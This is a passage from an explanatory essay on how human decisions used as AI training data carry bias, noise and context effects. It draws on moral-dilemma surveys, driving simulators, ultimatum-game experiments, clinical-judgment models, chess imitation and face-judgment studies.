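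The reply also presented new data from sliders that Moral Machine users could set after a session, one for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the settings mostly agreed with the earlier choices. Users still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, where the choices had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equal treatment. Social status was the exception. Users' choices favoured high-status characters, but they set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and his co-authors concluded that the choices may reflect an implicit bias and that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. This is about as direct evidence of contamination as a survey can provide, because the same people made the choices and then rejected the preference behind them.

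People's views on age are harder to determine. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas the slider responses favoured the young. The sliders started from an estimate based on the user's clicks, which may have kept people close to their earlier choices, while the pleasant wording of the equality option may have attracted people who hadn't thought about what it meant. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving prohibited any distinction by age. Finding out what the majority believes would not settle whether a car should follow the majority or the commission.

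### Steering instead of clicking

Someone who clicks on a drawing has unlimited time and doesn't have to steer, so researchers at the University of Osnabrück and elsewhere have put people at the wheel of virtual cars. Sütfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, had participants drive towards two obstacles, one in each lane, and choose which to hit. The obstacles were a random mix of objects, animals and people. A simple model that gave each obstacle a single value, and predicted that drivers would spare the more valuable one, described the choices well. Participants had either four seconds or one second to choose. Their choices were less consistent with one second, so time pressure added noise to the data.

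Faulhaber and colleagues (2018) used a similar set-up with groups of different sizes and ages, and participants mostly steered to minimise deaths. In a related Osnabrück experiment led by Lasse Bergmann, drivers would also sacrifice themselves to save others and would swerve onto a pavement if that saved more lives. FitzGeorge-Balfour reports in *Should ethics or human intuition drive the moral judgments of driverless cars?* that both choices conflict with the German commission's guidelines.

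In these experiments the driver can choose between two clear lanes, so a turn of the wheel is easier to interpret than it would be in a real emergency. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tested 31 students at the University of North Florida in a desktop simulator. The students drove at a constant 35 miles per hour, without working brakes, towards a bus and a truck in the oncoming lane. Two seconds before they met, the rear vehicle pulled out into the student's lane. The researchers counted a response as utilitarian, meaning aimed at the least overall harm, if it avoided the bus, which carried passengers.

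The bus and truck came into view four, five or seven seconds ahead. Averaged over both arrangements of the vehicles, 44 percent of responses were utilitarian at four seconds, 74 percent at five and 61 percent at seven. The averages hide a large difference between the arrangements:

| Time since the vehicles appeared | Utilitarian responses when the truck pulled out | When the bus pulled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
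| 4 seconds | 65% | 23% |
| 5 seconds | 84% | 65% |
| 7 seconds | 90% | 32% |

Wang and colleagues take the rise in the middle column as evidence that people make more utilitarian decisions when they have more time. However, every student met the scenarios in the same order, and those in which the truck pulled out ran from shortest to longest, at four, five and seven seconds, so the students may simply have improved with practice. The extra seconds also only gave them longer to watch two vehicles driving normally, because they always had the same two seconds to respond to the danger.

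The coding causes a deeper problem. A student who froze and drove straight on would hit whichever vehicle had pulled out, which counted as utilitarian if it was the truck and non-utilitarian if it was the bus. A driver with no moral view could therefore score 100 percent in one arrangement and 0 percent in the other. Students actually averaged 80 and 40 percent. They also swerved right about twice as often as left, a sensible habit in a country that drives on the right. Wang and colleagues conclude that the decisions were not arbitrary, which seems correct, but habit could explain much of the pattern. Software that imitated these students would learn to veer right, and a developer who relied on the coding might describe it as ethical.

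### What drivers did and what they thought was right

Pradhan, Jeong and Ross compared drivers' actions with their principles more directly in *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?* (2019). Sixteen experienced drivers sat in a full-size car facing large screens. They drove uneventfully for more than ten minutes before a truck swung out from behind an oncoming school bus and the car's brakes stopped working. They could hit the truck, steer right, into barriers, or steer left, into the bus. Afterwards they watched a video of the situation and chose the response they considered most ethical.

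In the interview, 11 of the 16 drivers chose a response that would have spared the bus, but only 7 had spared it while driving. Eight had done what they later called most ethical. Of the other eight, six had hit the bus but said afterwards that the driver should avoid it, and two had done the reverse. With so few people, a split of six to two could easily occur by chance (p = 0.29).

Even if a larger study confirmed the gap, it wouldn't show that the drivers had chosen to endanger children. Nobody described the crash as an ethical choice until the researchers raised the subject, and Pradhan and colleagues doubt that all the drivers noticed the bus. Fourteen of the 16 braked hard, which suggests that they were trying to avoid any crash, not choosing between two. The recording shows a car turning left into a bus, but not whether the driver weighed the lives involved or saw only the truck.

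Pradhan and his co-authors treat the mismatch as a reason to distrust surveys, because answers given at leisure may not reflect what people do. That is right for predicting human driving, but the interview may be the better record of the drivers' principles, since the drivers knew their options and had time to compare them.

### Haste and point of view

Drawings on a website can produce some of the same distortions as a simulator. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that used images adapted from the Moral Machine. In the simplest version, a self-driving car must kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. Participants were asked to imagine themselves as the passenger, the pedestrian or an onlooker, and had either 5 or 30 seconds to answer.

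In the first study, hurried participants sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for unhurried participants. But the survey software let people overrun their time limit, so the researchers dropped anyone in the hurried group who took more than seven seconds and anyone in the unhurried group who took less. These exclusions removed about a quarter of the 807 participants. They also kept people who naturally decide fast in the hurried group while removing them from the unhurried one. If such people tend to spare pedestrians, the gap could have appeared even if time pressure had no effect.

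The seventh study, run in a Danish laboratory, avoided this problem. The software enforced the limits, and the researchers excluded nobody. Each of 128 participants judged 28 dilemmas from all three points of view. The dilemmas varied in how many people were at risk, whether children were among them and whether the pedestrians were crossing on red. The table shows how often participants sacrificed the pedestrians.

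| Imagined point of view | Up to 60 seconds | Under 5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 43% | 32% |
| Onlooker | 50% | 39% |
| Passenger | 58% | 55% |

Haste lowered the figure by 11 points for pedestrians and onlookers and by 3 points for passengers. The shift was always towards sparing people on foot, so it was a bias and not just noise. Only 128 people made the study's 10,752 decisions, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the estimates are less certain than they would be if every decision were independent.

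Unhurried answers are a better guide to people's principles if principles should reflect careful thought, although 60 seconds doesn't allow much of it. Some people might still stand by their quick answer. A driver who has learned never to aim a car at a pedestrian may think that rule is worth keeping, and that they abandoned it only because they had more time to calculate.

Point of view affected the same participants' choices more than haste did. They sacrificed the pedestrians more often when they imagined being passengers than when they imagined being pedestrians, by 15 points when they had time and 23 points when they were in a hurry. Most people would probably agree that a car's rule shouldn't depend on which role the person answering imagines, and by that principle the shift is contamination. Telling participants to imagine being the passenger may have encouraged them to protect themselves,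 so the effect could be smaller when nobody mentions a point of view.

Asking people to be neutral doesn't necessarily help. In the six online studies, onlookers answered much as passengers did. Frank and colleagues think this is because most of their participants often travelled by car, and they warn that surveys of the American public will underrepresent the pedestrian's side. A developer could survey thousands of supposedly impartial people and still build a car that favours its owner.

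The most extreme result came from a dilemma with two passengers and one pedestrian. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian, 4 percent of the hurried group and 60 percent of the unhurried group would sacrifice the pedestrian to save the two passengers. The groups averaged fewer than 50 people and the researchers again excluded participants by speed, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. But a similar study in which one of the passengers was a child found 12 and 57 percent.

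In one study, participants' choices changed with an incidental detail of the drawing: whether the passenger sat in the front left seat or in the back. The passenger could not control the car from either seat, and the drawing had no steering wheel. Yet participants sacrificed the pedestrian about 35 percent of the time when the passenger sat in the back, compared with 20 percent when the passenger sat in front. They seem to have blamed the person in what would normally be the driver's seat.

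In another study, participants were more lenient towards a pedestrian who crossed on red than towards one who used a crossing normally, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers noticed that the red light in the drawing could be mistaken for the car's. In the Danish study they drew separate lights for the car and the pedestrians, and crossing on red multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.6. A system trained on responses to the first drawing would have learned a tolerance for jaywalking that the participants probably didn't have.

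### What other people chose

People's choices also depend on what they believe others have chosen. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked participants to program a car that would either hit five pedestrians or save them at the driver's expense. Death is certain in the Moral Machine's scenarios, but this study varied how badly each side was likely to be hurt. People were more willing to risk themselves when the danger to the pedestrians was greater.

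In the last of four experiments, the team also told participants what their peers had done. In one condition, the share willing to risk their own health rose from 30 to 50 percent when they learned that others had done so, Blumenthal (2021) reports in *What Might Sheep and Driverless Cars Have in Common?*, written for the University of Southern California. But Gratch warned that people become more selfish when they hear that their peers don't care.

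Whether following others contaminates the data depends on why people did it. One person might believe she should take a risk for strangers only if they would do the same for her, so her peers' choices are relevant information, while another might just want to fit in.

Seeing other people's choices can also bias data from projects that aren't studying that effect. After each session, the Moral Machine shows users how their priorities compare with the average of all previous users. Anyone who starts a second session has already seen that average. If seeing it pulls their choices towards the average, the data will show more agreement than if everyone had decided alone.

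### Ordinary traffic decisions

North Carolina State University researchers Dario Cecchini and Veljko Dubljević argue that crashes with two fatal outcomes are the wrong scenarios for studying driving ethics. In the university's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’*, they point out that drivers constantly make smaller moral decisions, such as whether to speed, run a red light or pull over for an ambulance. These decisions can lead to such crashes, which are rare, and there is little data on how people judge them.

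Their method uses seven everyday scenarios in virtual reality. In one, a parent driving a child to school reaches a traffic light. The researchers vary the agent (a caring or an abusive parent), the deed (braking at a yellow light or running a red one) and the consequence (arriving on time or causing an accident), which gives eight versions of the scenario. Each participant sees one version of every scenario and rates the driver's behaviour from one to ten.

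The participants here are judges, so their driving reflexes can't affect the data, and they don't have to choose a victim. But other things might influence their ratings. They might rate the same stop at the same light more harshly when the driver is an abusive parent, or when it leads to an accident the driver couldn't have foreseen. A self-driving car has no personal history like the parent's, so a developer would want to remove the influence of the driver's character. The design makes this possible because it varies character separately from action, which a collection of ordinary dashcam clips with ratings wouldn't do.

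When NC State announced the method, the team had piloted the scenarios but not yet collected data from thousands of people. *Goodness behind a wheel*, which applies the same three-part model to traffic simulations, mentions proposals to combine lay people's intuitions with expert judgment. That could help with the accident example, since experts may be better at separating a bad decision from bad luck.

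### Real mice

None of these studies puts anyone in danger, so they can't show whether people would choose the same way if the harm were real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) came closer in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They showed participants two cages, one holding five live mice and the other holding one. A machine was about to give the five a painful electric shock, and participants could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. Participants didn't know that the machine wouldn't shock any mice.

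With real mice in front of them, 84 percent of people pressed a button to harm one mouse and spare five. When researchers only described the situation to another group, 66 percent said they would press it. Participants had also answered written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, but their answers didn't predict who pressed the button.

The second finding matters more for training data. A developer could correct for a shift that affects everyone equally, but not if a person's hypothetical answers don't predict what that person will do. However, the experiment doesn't quite establish that the answers fail to predict behavior. Each participant chose only once whether to press, and a single act is a noisy measure of a person's dispositions. Most people pressed, so there was also little variation to predict. And someone may reasonably apply different principles to a brief shock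 for a mouse and the death of a human being.

The gap between 66 and 84 percent also does not show which choice people would endorse. Seeing five mice may have made the participants realise what was at stake, or the countdown and button may have made them feel they had to act.

### Simulated triage

Medical triage has the same shortage of real cases as crash ethics. When a bombing or battle leaves more casualties than medics can treat, even experienced people disagree about whom to help first. In 2022 the American military research agency DARPA started a programme called In the Moment to build decision systems for such situations. Its researchers present decision-makers with simulated casualties, use their choices to measure the attributes that guide their decisions, and try to build software with similar attributes. They then study whether people would be willing to let the software decide.

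Hu, Ray and colleagues published an early product of this work, a set of 62 triage scenarios, in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). They labelled the possible answers by six attributes, including fairness and moral desert, the idea that people to blame for an emergency have a weaker claim to help. They then showed that instructions could steer language models towards answers that fit a chosen attribute.

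That tests whether software can follow a given profile, but not whether the profile is right for the medic it represents. A medic who answers written scenarios in a quiet room might weigh blame more lightly than she would beside a wounded attacker, and she might prefer the answer she gave in the quiet room. The programme aims to copy the judgment of people whom others trust, so it matters a good deal whether these medics are trusted for how they act under fire or for what they believe when they have time to think.

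### Choosing for a machine that learns

Even when a simulation matches reality in every detail, people can choose differently if they know that a machine will learn from their choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers below about 30 percent of the sum, although a player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

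In the first experiment of Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, 213 people each accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from a human and half from an AI. The researchers told about half of the participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon as a reminder. These participants rejected more offers of $3 or less than the others did (p = 0.01). The two groups treated offers of $4 or more the same way, and whether an offer came from a human or an AI made no clear difference.

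Self-interest does not seem to fully explain why people rejected unfair offers more often when training an AI. In a second experiment by Treiman and colleagues, some participants trained an AI that only other people would face, and they too rejected unfair offers more often. Self-interest may still have played a part when participants expected to face the AI themselves, because an AI that learns that people refuse $2 may offer $4 next time. Kool told TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, that participants seemed to think it was worth giving up a little money now to make more later.

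Participants gave up little money when they rejected an offer, because they received only 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $2 offer cost 10 cents if that round was chosen, and less than half a cent on average. People might reject fewer offers if each rejection cost them an hour's pay.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU, the researchers' university. The shift appeared again whether or not participants could benefit from it. Some participants then played again after the researchers told them that their answers would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. Participants might also have wanted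 to be consistent, or have decided while training the AI that they had been too willing to accept bad offers.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) found a narrower effect in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*. They used the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. Telling participants that their choices would train an algorithm for later participants made them choose equal splits more often, but only if the algorithm's decisions could also hurt them. This conflicts with the finding that people will train an AI to be fair purely for others' benefit, though the different games may explain why. A participant who rejects a mean offer in the ultimatum game punishes whoever made it, which many people find satisfying in itself, whereas a dictator who shares equally has no one to punish and ends up with less money.

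### Contamination or a better answer

People who train a machine may change their choices because they think harder about the consequences, or because the situation makes them react more strongly. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* Participants trained an AI to respond to offers of money, including offers that some of them would make in a later session. A participant who thought through the consequences should accept every offer, because she would collect the money now and teach the AI to accept the unfair offers she planned to make later. In three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers instead.

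Treiman and colleagues infer that people rely more on intuition when they train AI. The results count against selfish calculation, but they don't show that participants weren't thinking carefully. Someone could reject an offer after careful thought because they had decided that machines shouldn't put up with unfair treatment. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said of the 2024 experiments that participants might not have considered the future at all and "could just be taking the easy way out". The researchers had not asked them about their motives.

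Suppose a woman would normally accept $2 out of $10, because $2 is better than nothing, but refuses when she learns that an AI will study her answer. She may now be deciding what the AI should learn to regard as an acceptable offer, as well as whether she wants the money. If the developer wants to predict which offers people accept, her refusal is misleading, like the changed verdict of Kahneman's fingerprint analyst. But it may be the better answer if the developer wants software that makes fair offers, because it takes account of the people the software will affect.

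On that view, the Moral Machine's users had an advantage over the drivers in the simulators. The website asked them what a self-driving car should do, so they knew they were choosing a rule for a machine, while Pradhan's drivers thought they were just driving.

The refusals that continued after the training ended are harder to defend. If the woman turned down $2 only to teach the AI, she no longer has that reason. Unless she has changed her mind about what counts as a fair offer, by her own standard her later refusals are contaminated. A developer who collects them as examples of her ordinary behaviour would have no way of knowing that she had once trained an AI.

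## What training does with bias and with noise

Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit the recorded decisions as closely as possible. Errors in those decisions tend to cancel out unless they correlate with something in the files, such as an applicant's group, in which case the model tends to reproduce them. The developer can then magnify these errors, often unintentionally, when turning the model's predictions into decisions.

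### A loan reviewer's good and bad days

Suppose a bank employee reviews loan applications from two groups, A and B, whose members are equally qualified. On average, she approves 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, so her bias lowers group B's approval rate by 10 percentage points. Her approval rate for each group also rises 8 points on days when she is in a good mood and falls 8 points on days when she is in a bad mood. The bank trains a model on her files to predict the chance that she would approve an application. The files show each applicant's group but not her mood.

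| | Approved on good days | Approved on bad days | Learned if both groups get equal shares of good and bad days | Learned if 75% of A's files fall on good days and 75% of B's on bad days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 68% | 52% | 60% | 64% |
| Group B | 58% | 42% | 50% | 46% |

If the reviewer's good and bad days fall evenly on both groups, the extra approvals on good days cancel out the missing ones on bad days. The model then learns 60 and 50, which reflect her bias but not her moods.

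The last column comes from weighting the days by how often each group met them:

group A: 0.75 × 68 + 0.25 × 52 = 64

group B: 0.25 × 58 + 0.75 × 42 = 46

Mood alone has widened the gap from 10 points to 18. Statisticians call this confounding. Group and mood vary together, so the effect of one appears in the records as an effect of the other. Collecting a million more files in the same way would only make the estimates of 64 and 46 more precise. The files would still look exactly like those of an even-tempered reviewer with an 18-point bias.

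This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, the bank might send her the files from one neighbourhood on Monday mornings and from another on Friday afternoons. In the Israeli parole hearings, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session. If tiredness really made the judges harsher, a model trained on their rulings would add the effect of tiredness to whatever disadvantage those prisoners already had.

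If the bank deletes the group from the files, and the groups are the same size and differ in nothing else recorded there, the model predicts 55 percent for everyone and the gap disappears. But files usually contain stand-ins for the group, as surname and place of birth were at St George's. Suppose half the applicants live in a postcode where 90 percent of people belong to group A, and the rest in one where 90 percent belong to group B. With moods spread evenly, the model learns 59 percent for the first postcode (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50) and 51 percent for the second. Most of the gap returns, and it now also lowers the predictions for members of group A who live in the second postcode.

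### From predictions to decisions

The bank still has to turn a prediction, such as 60 percent, into a decision. Suppose it approves everyone whose prediction is above 55 percent. If moods are spread evenly, the system approves every applicant from group A and none from group B, even though the reviewer it copied approved half of group B.

The model has learned her approval rates exactly. The cut-off widens the gap between the groups by treating 60 percent as a yes and 50 percent as a no. If the bank instead approved applicants by lottery, with a 60 percent chance for group A and 50 percent for group B, it would reproduce her gap without enlarging it, but the lottery would be hard to justify to an applicant who lost.

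The cut-off matters as much as the size of the gap. The bias has no effect on the outcome at 45 percent, where everyone passes, or at 70 percent, where nobody does. At 62 percent, the files with evenly spread moods would lead the bank to reject both groups, while the files confounded by an accident of scheduling would lead it to approve loans for all of group A.

Real applicants differ in income, debts and other ways, so a cut-off rarely separates two groups this completely. An applicant with an excellent record passes whichever group they belong to. The bias changes the outcome for applicants near the cut-off, so the number of people it harms depends on how many are there. Ranking can similarly enlarge a small gap, as it did in the film experiments by Agan and her co-authors.

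### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

A cut-off can also improve decisions. Suppose nine reviewers judge the same application and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. A model that is trained on their decisions and outputs the most likely answer will roughly match the majority, so it can be more accurate than any one reviewer.

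Psychologists found something similar long before modern machine learning, using models that copied only one person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, observes that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue, illness and distractions all add occasion noise to his judgments. This noise can only make him less accurate, so a formula that captured his usual way of judging without the noise might do better than he does.

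Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. He chose the weights to match the psychologist's judgments as closely as possible, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared how well the psychologist's judgments and the formula's results correlated with those diagnoses.

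Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than their psychologists. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their formulas. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72 percent of the comparisons.

An equation shows where the gain comes from:

judge's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

E measures how well a linear formula can predict the actual diagnoses, and S measures how well one can predict the judge's diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high if the judge gives sensible weights to the scores. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices real patterns that a linear formula can't express, such as two scores that matter only in combination.

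For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, E was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first part of the equation comes to about 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. A formula that copies the psychologist is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is G × E, or 0.31. Copying therefore raised accuracy by about 0.07 by removing inconsistency and lowered it by about 0.05 by discarding insight that didn't fit the formula.

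In one of the seven groups of patients in Goldberg's data, however, C was 0.19 and the psychologists clearly outperformed their formulas, by 0.20 to 0.13. A developer who removes everything irregular from an expert's decisions will therefore sometimes remove expertise too.

The diagnoses were also human judgments, although they drew on more information than the questionnaire. If the hospitals' clinicians and the psychologists shared a mistaken belief, applying it consistently would have made the formula look more accurate.

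Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' judgments of each patient. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. A formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

### How much of the expert survives in the formula

To test whether these formulas distil an expert's wisdom, Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared them with formulas whose weights were random or equal. For the random weights, he and Bernard Corrigan kept the sign of each weight, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour, but drew its size at random. For the equal weights, they first put the factors on a common scale. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

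| Task | Judges | Formulas copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting the same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting how faculty would later rate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
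| Estimating values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The formulas that copied the judges beat them in all five studies. But formulas with random weights did about as well as the copies on average, and formulas with equal weights did better than both every time. The judges had helped by choosing which factors to consider and whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Their views on how much each factor mattered added little or made the predictions worse.

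Dawes knew of one published exception, a study of lending. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, and formulas fitted to their judgments classified 72 percent correctly. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after correcting for a few extreme financial ratios, and 72 percent of the formulas did better than the officers they were fitted to. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, more than the officers did.

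These results are encouraging about noise but provide almost no evidence about prejudice. The factors were test scores, grades and financial ratios, and nearly all of them deserved some weight in the direction the judges gave them. Nobody tested a factor that deserved no weight. A formula fitted to the decisions of a loan officer who marks down applicants from a certain neighbourhood would keep the penalty, as Franglen's program did with foreign names. It would apply the penalty even to applicants he would have approved on a generous day.

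Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965, in a passage Goldberg quotes, that fitting a formula to several judges can remove their individual quirks, but the formula will reproduce any misconception they share about a piece of information.

### Learning to fly from a log

Demonstrations can work the same way as judgments. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) recorded people's actions as they flew a simulated aircraft. A program turned the log into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, such as raising the nose if the plane is too low. The team then switched the simulator to autopilot and had the tree fly a strict flight plan.

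A pilot's log contains overcorrections and late reactions as well as skill. If the pilot sometimes pulls slightly too hard and sometimes slightly too softly, a decision tree that learns the usual response to each situation can fly more smoothly than the pilot did. Researchers saw this when they built an autopilot by copying a human pilot of a simulated F-16 fighter. The autopilot held the plane under tighter control than the pilot had, which they called a clean-up effect.

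Differences between pilots are harder to remove. Suppose two pilots must turn to avoid a hill, and one always passes it on the left and the other on the right. Both routes are safe, so there is no error for averaging to remove, and averaging their steering would send the plane into the hill. Choosing the most common action at each moment avoids that crash but could still combine the start of one pilot's manoeuvre with the end of the other's.

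The same applies to principled disagreement. If one triage officer gives priority to the youngest patients and another to those who have waited longest, the average of their decisions may be a policy that neither would defend. Averaging one person's repeated decisions, or the decisions of people who share a principle, is therefore safer than averaging the decisions of everyone whose records are available.

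### Chess players and their stronger copy

Chess offers a cleaner test, because ratings measure players' strength. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on games from the website Lichess between players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to the rules or the board.

How the models chose their moves made a large difference. At a temperature setting of 1, a model plays each move about as often as it predicts the players would have. If it predicts that 60 percent would have castled, it castles about 60 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the model play the most popular move more often, and near zero it almost always does. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. If one of two possible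 moves has a 60 percent share, the model plays it 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1.

At a temperature near zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than that of any player in their training data.

Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Weak players make different mistakes, so if 40 percent find the right move in a position and the other 60 percent scatter among ten bad ones, the right move is still the most popular. The data support this account. At low temperature, the model trained on the weakest players chose a chess engine's preferred move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent at temperature 1. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This pattern fits the idea that the vote mainly prevents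 serious blunders.

They also prove that the low temperature is necessary in their setting. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 plays each move as often as the players do on average, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. The proof assumes that every player contributes equally in every position. A model that gave more weight to whoever was strongest in a given kind of position might outperform the best player even at temperature 1.

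The third model learned from players rated up to 1500 and did not surpass them. The proposed reason is that better players make more similar mistakes. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who slips at random, but a 1500 player lacks ideas that a 2000 player has, so his mistakes aren't just random slips. The higher-rated group's moves did vary less, at least in positions common enough to compare. Three models provide only suggestive evidence, but the result matches what Cronbach and Gleser expected of judges.

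Part of the gain may arise simply because people who play online have a clock, get tired and sometimes watch television during games, while the models had none of these problems. The players' ratings include the games they lost for these reasons. The gain would still come from removing noise, but that noise would come from the players' circumstances as much as from their understanding of chess.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

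Models trained to copy clinicians, pilots or chess players outperform them only when the human errors are largely independent and point in different directions, so that they don't add up to a consistent bias.

Even a modest dependence between errors limits what averaging can achieve. Suppose many reviewers score an application, and each one's error has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of r, the average over n reviewers has an error with this standard deviation:

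10 × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If individual reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 reviewers' scores has a standard error of 1 point when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between errors, the standard error is 4.6 points, and adding a million more reviewers would only reduce it to about 4.5. Reviewers' errors might be correlated because they attended the same training or read the same misleading summary at the top of each file.

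A majority vote is also less accurate than a single reviewer on cases that reviewers usually get wrong. If each of nine independent reviewers has a 40 percent chance of judging a certain kind of case correctly, the majority is right only 27 percent of the time. A model trained to copy reviewers can therefore be more accurate than they are overall but less accurate on the cases they usually misjudge.

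The loan example shows that reviewers' errors must also be unrelated to anything the model can use, such as the applicant's group or postcode, and independence between reviewers doesn't guarantee this.

### A network that learned to see sadness

Noise can also magnify a bias, as an experiment on judging faces shows, although it has looked harmless so far when spread evenly. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers knew the right answer because they had blended the faces from sad and happy photographs. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

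Participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. This small bias was mostly a beginner's error, falling from nearly 7 points in the first quarter of the session to less than 2 points afterwards.

The researchers then trained a neural network on the participants' 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65 percent of them as more sad, a bias of 15 points, compared with 3 points in the participants' answers. The network was capable of the task, since it reached 96 percent accuracy with almost no bias when trained on the correct answers.

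Glickman and Sharot suspected that the noise in people's answers was responsible. To test this, they created two more sets of labels, both biased towards "sad" by 3 points.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias of the labels | Bias of the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers with a few switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
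| Random answers with a slight lean to "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The last row shows the loan cut-off effect in its purest form. If the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the best guess is always the more common label. The network called every set sad, which matched 53 percent of its training labels. With accurate labels, the network can classify nearly every set from the faces, so the slight lean toward sad has almost no effect.

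The network trained on people's answers was also slightly more accurate than they were, at 66 percent against 63, though with 300 test sets that difference could be chance. A developer who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong with the network, even though its bias was five times that of the people.

### Why noisier labels can produce a larger gap

To see the effect of noise, suppose the loan reviewer's applicants in each group are spread evenly in strength from −10 to +10. A careful reviewer gives a group A applicant a 50 percent chance of approval plus 4 percentage points for each unit of strength, so the weakest have a 10 percent chance and the strongest 90 percent. An equally strong applicant from group B has a chance 5 points lower. The bank trains a model on her decisions and approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50 percent.

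An applicant from group A then needs a strength above 0, and half of them pass. An applicant from group B needs 5 / 4 = 1.25 more units of strength to make up 5 points. About 44 percent of group B passes, which is 6 percentage points lower than group A.

A second reviewer guesses much of the time, so each unit of strength raises an applicant's chance of approval by only 1 percentage point. Like the first reviewer, he approves group B 5 points less often. Applicants from group B therefore need 5 extra units of strength to pass, and only 25 percent of them do. The gap in pass rates is 25 points, although the difference between the groups is the same in both reviewers' records.

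An audit that finds a small gap in the training data should also measure how consistent the decisions are. A small gap is most worrying where people change their answers most. In the kidney studies, software made more errors in predicting the decisions of the least stable participants, and a small shared bias could push many of those uncertain cases in the same direction.

Noise doesn't always magnify a bias. If the second reviewer saw every applicant from group B as 1 unit weaker than they were, and also guessed often, the guessing would shrink the recorded gap between the groups along with the influence of strength. Applicants from group B would still need exactly 1 extra unit, however often he guessed. Noise magnifies a bias when the bias operates separately from the evidence, for example as a habit of answering "no" when unsure about someone from group B.

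### Passing the bias back to people

Glickman and Sharot next had new participants judge faces alongside the network. Each participant answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, participants changed theirs about a third of the time.

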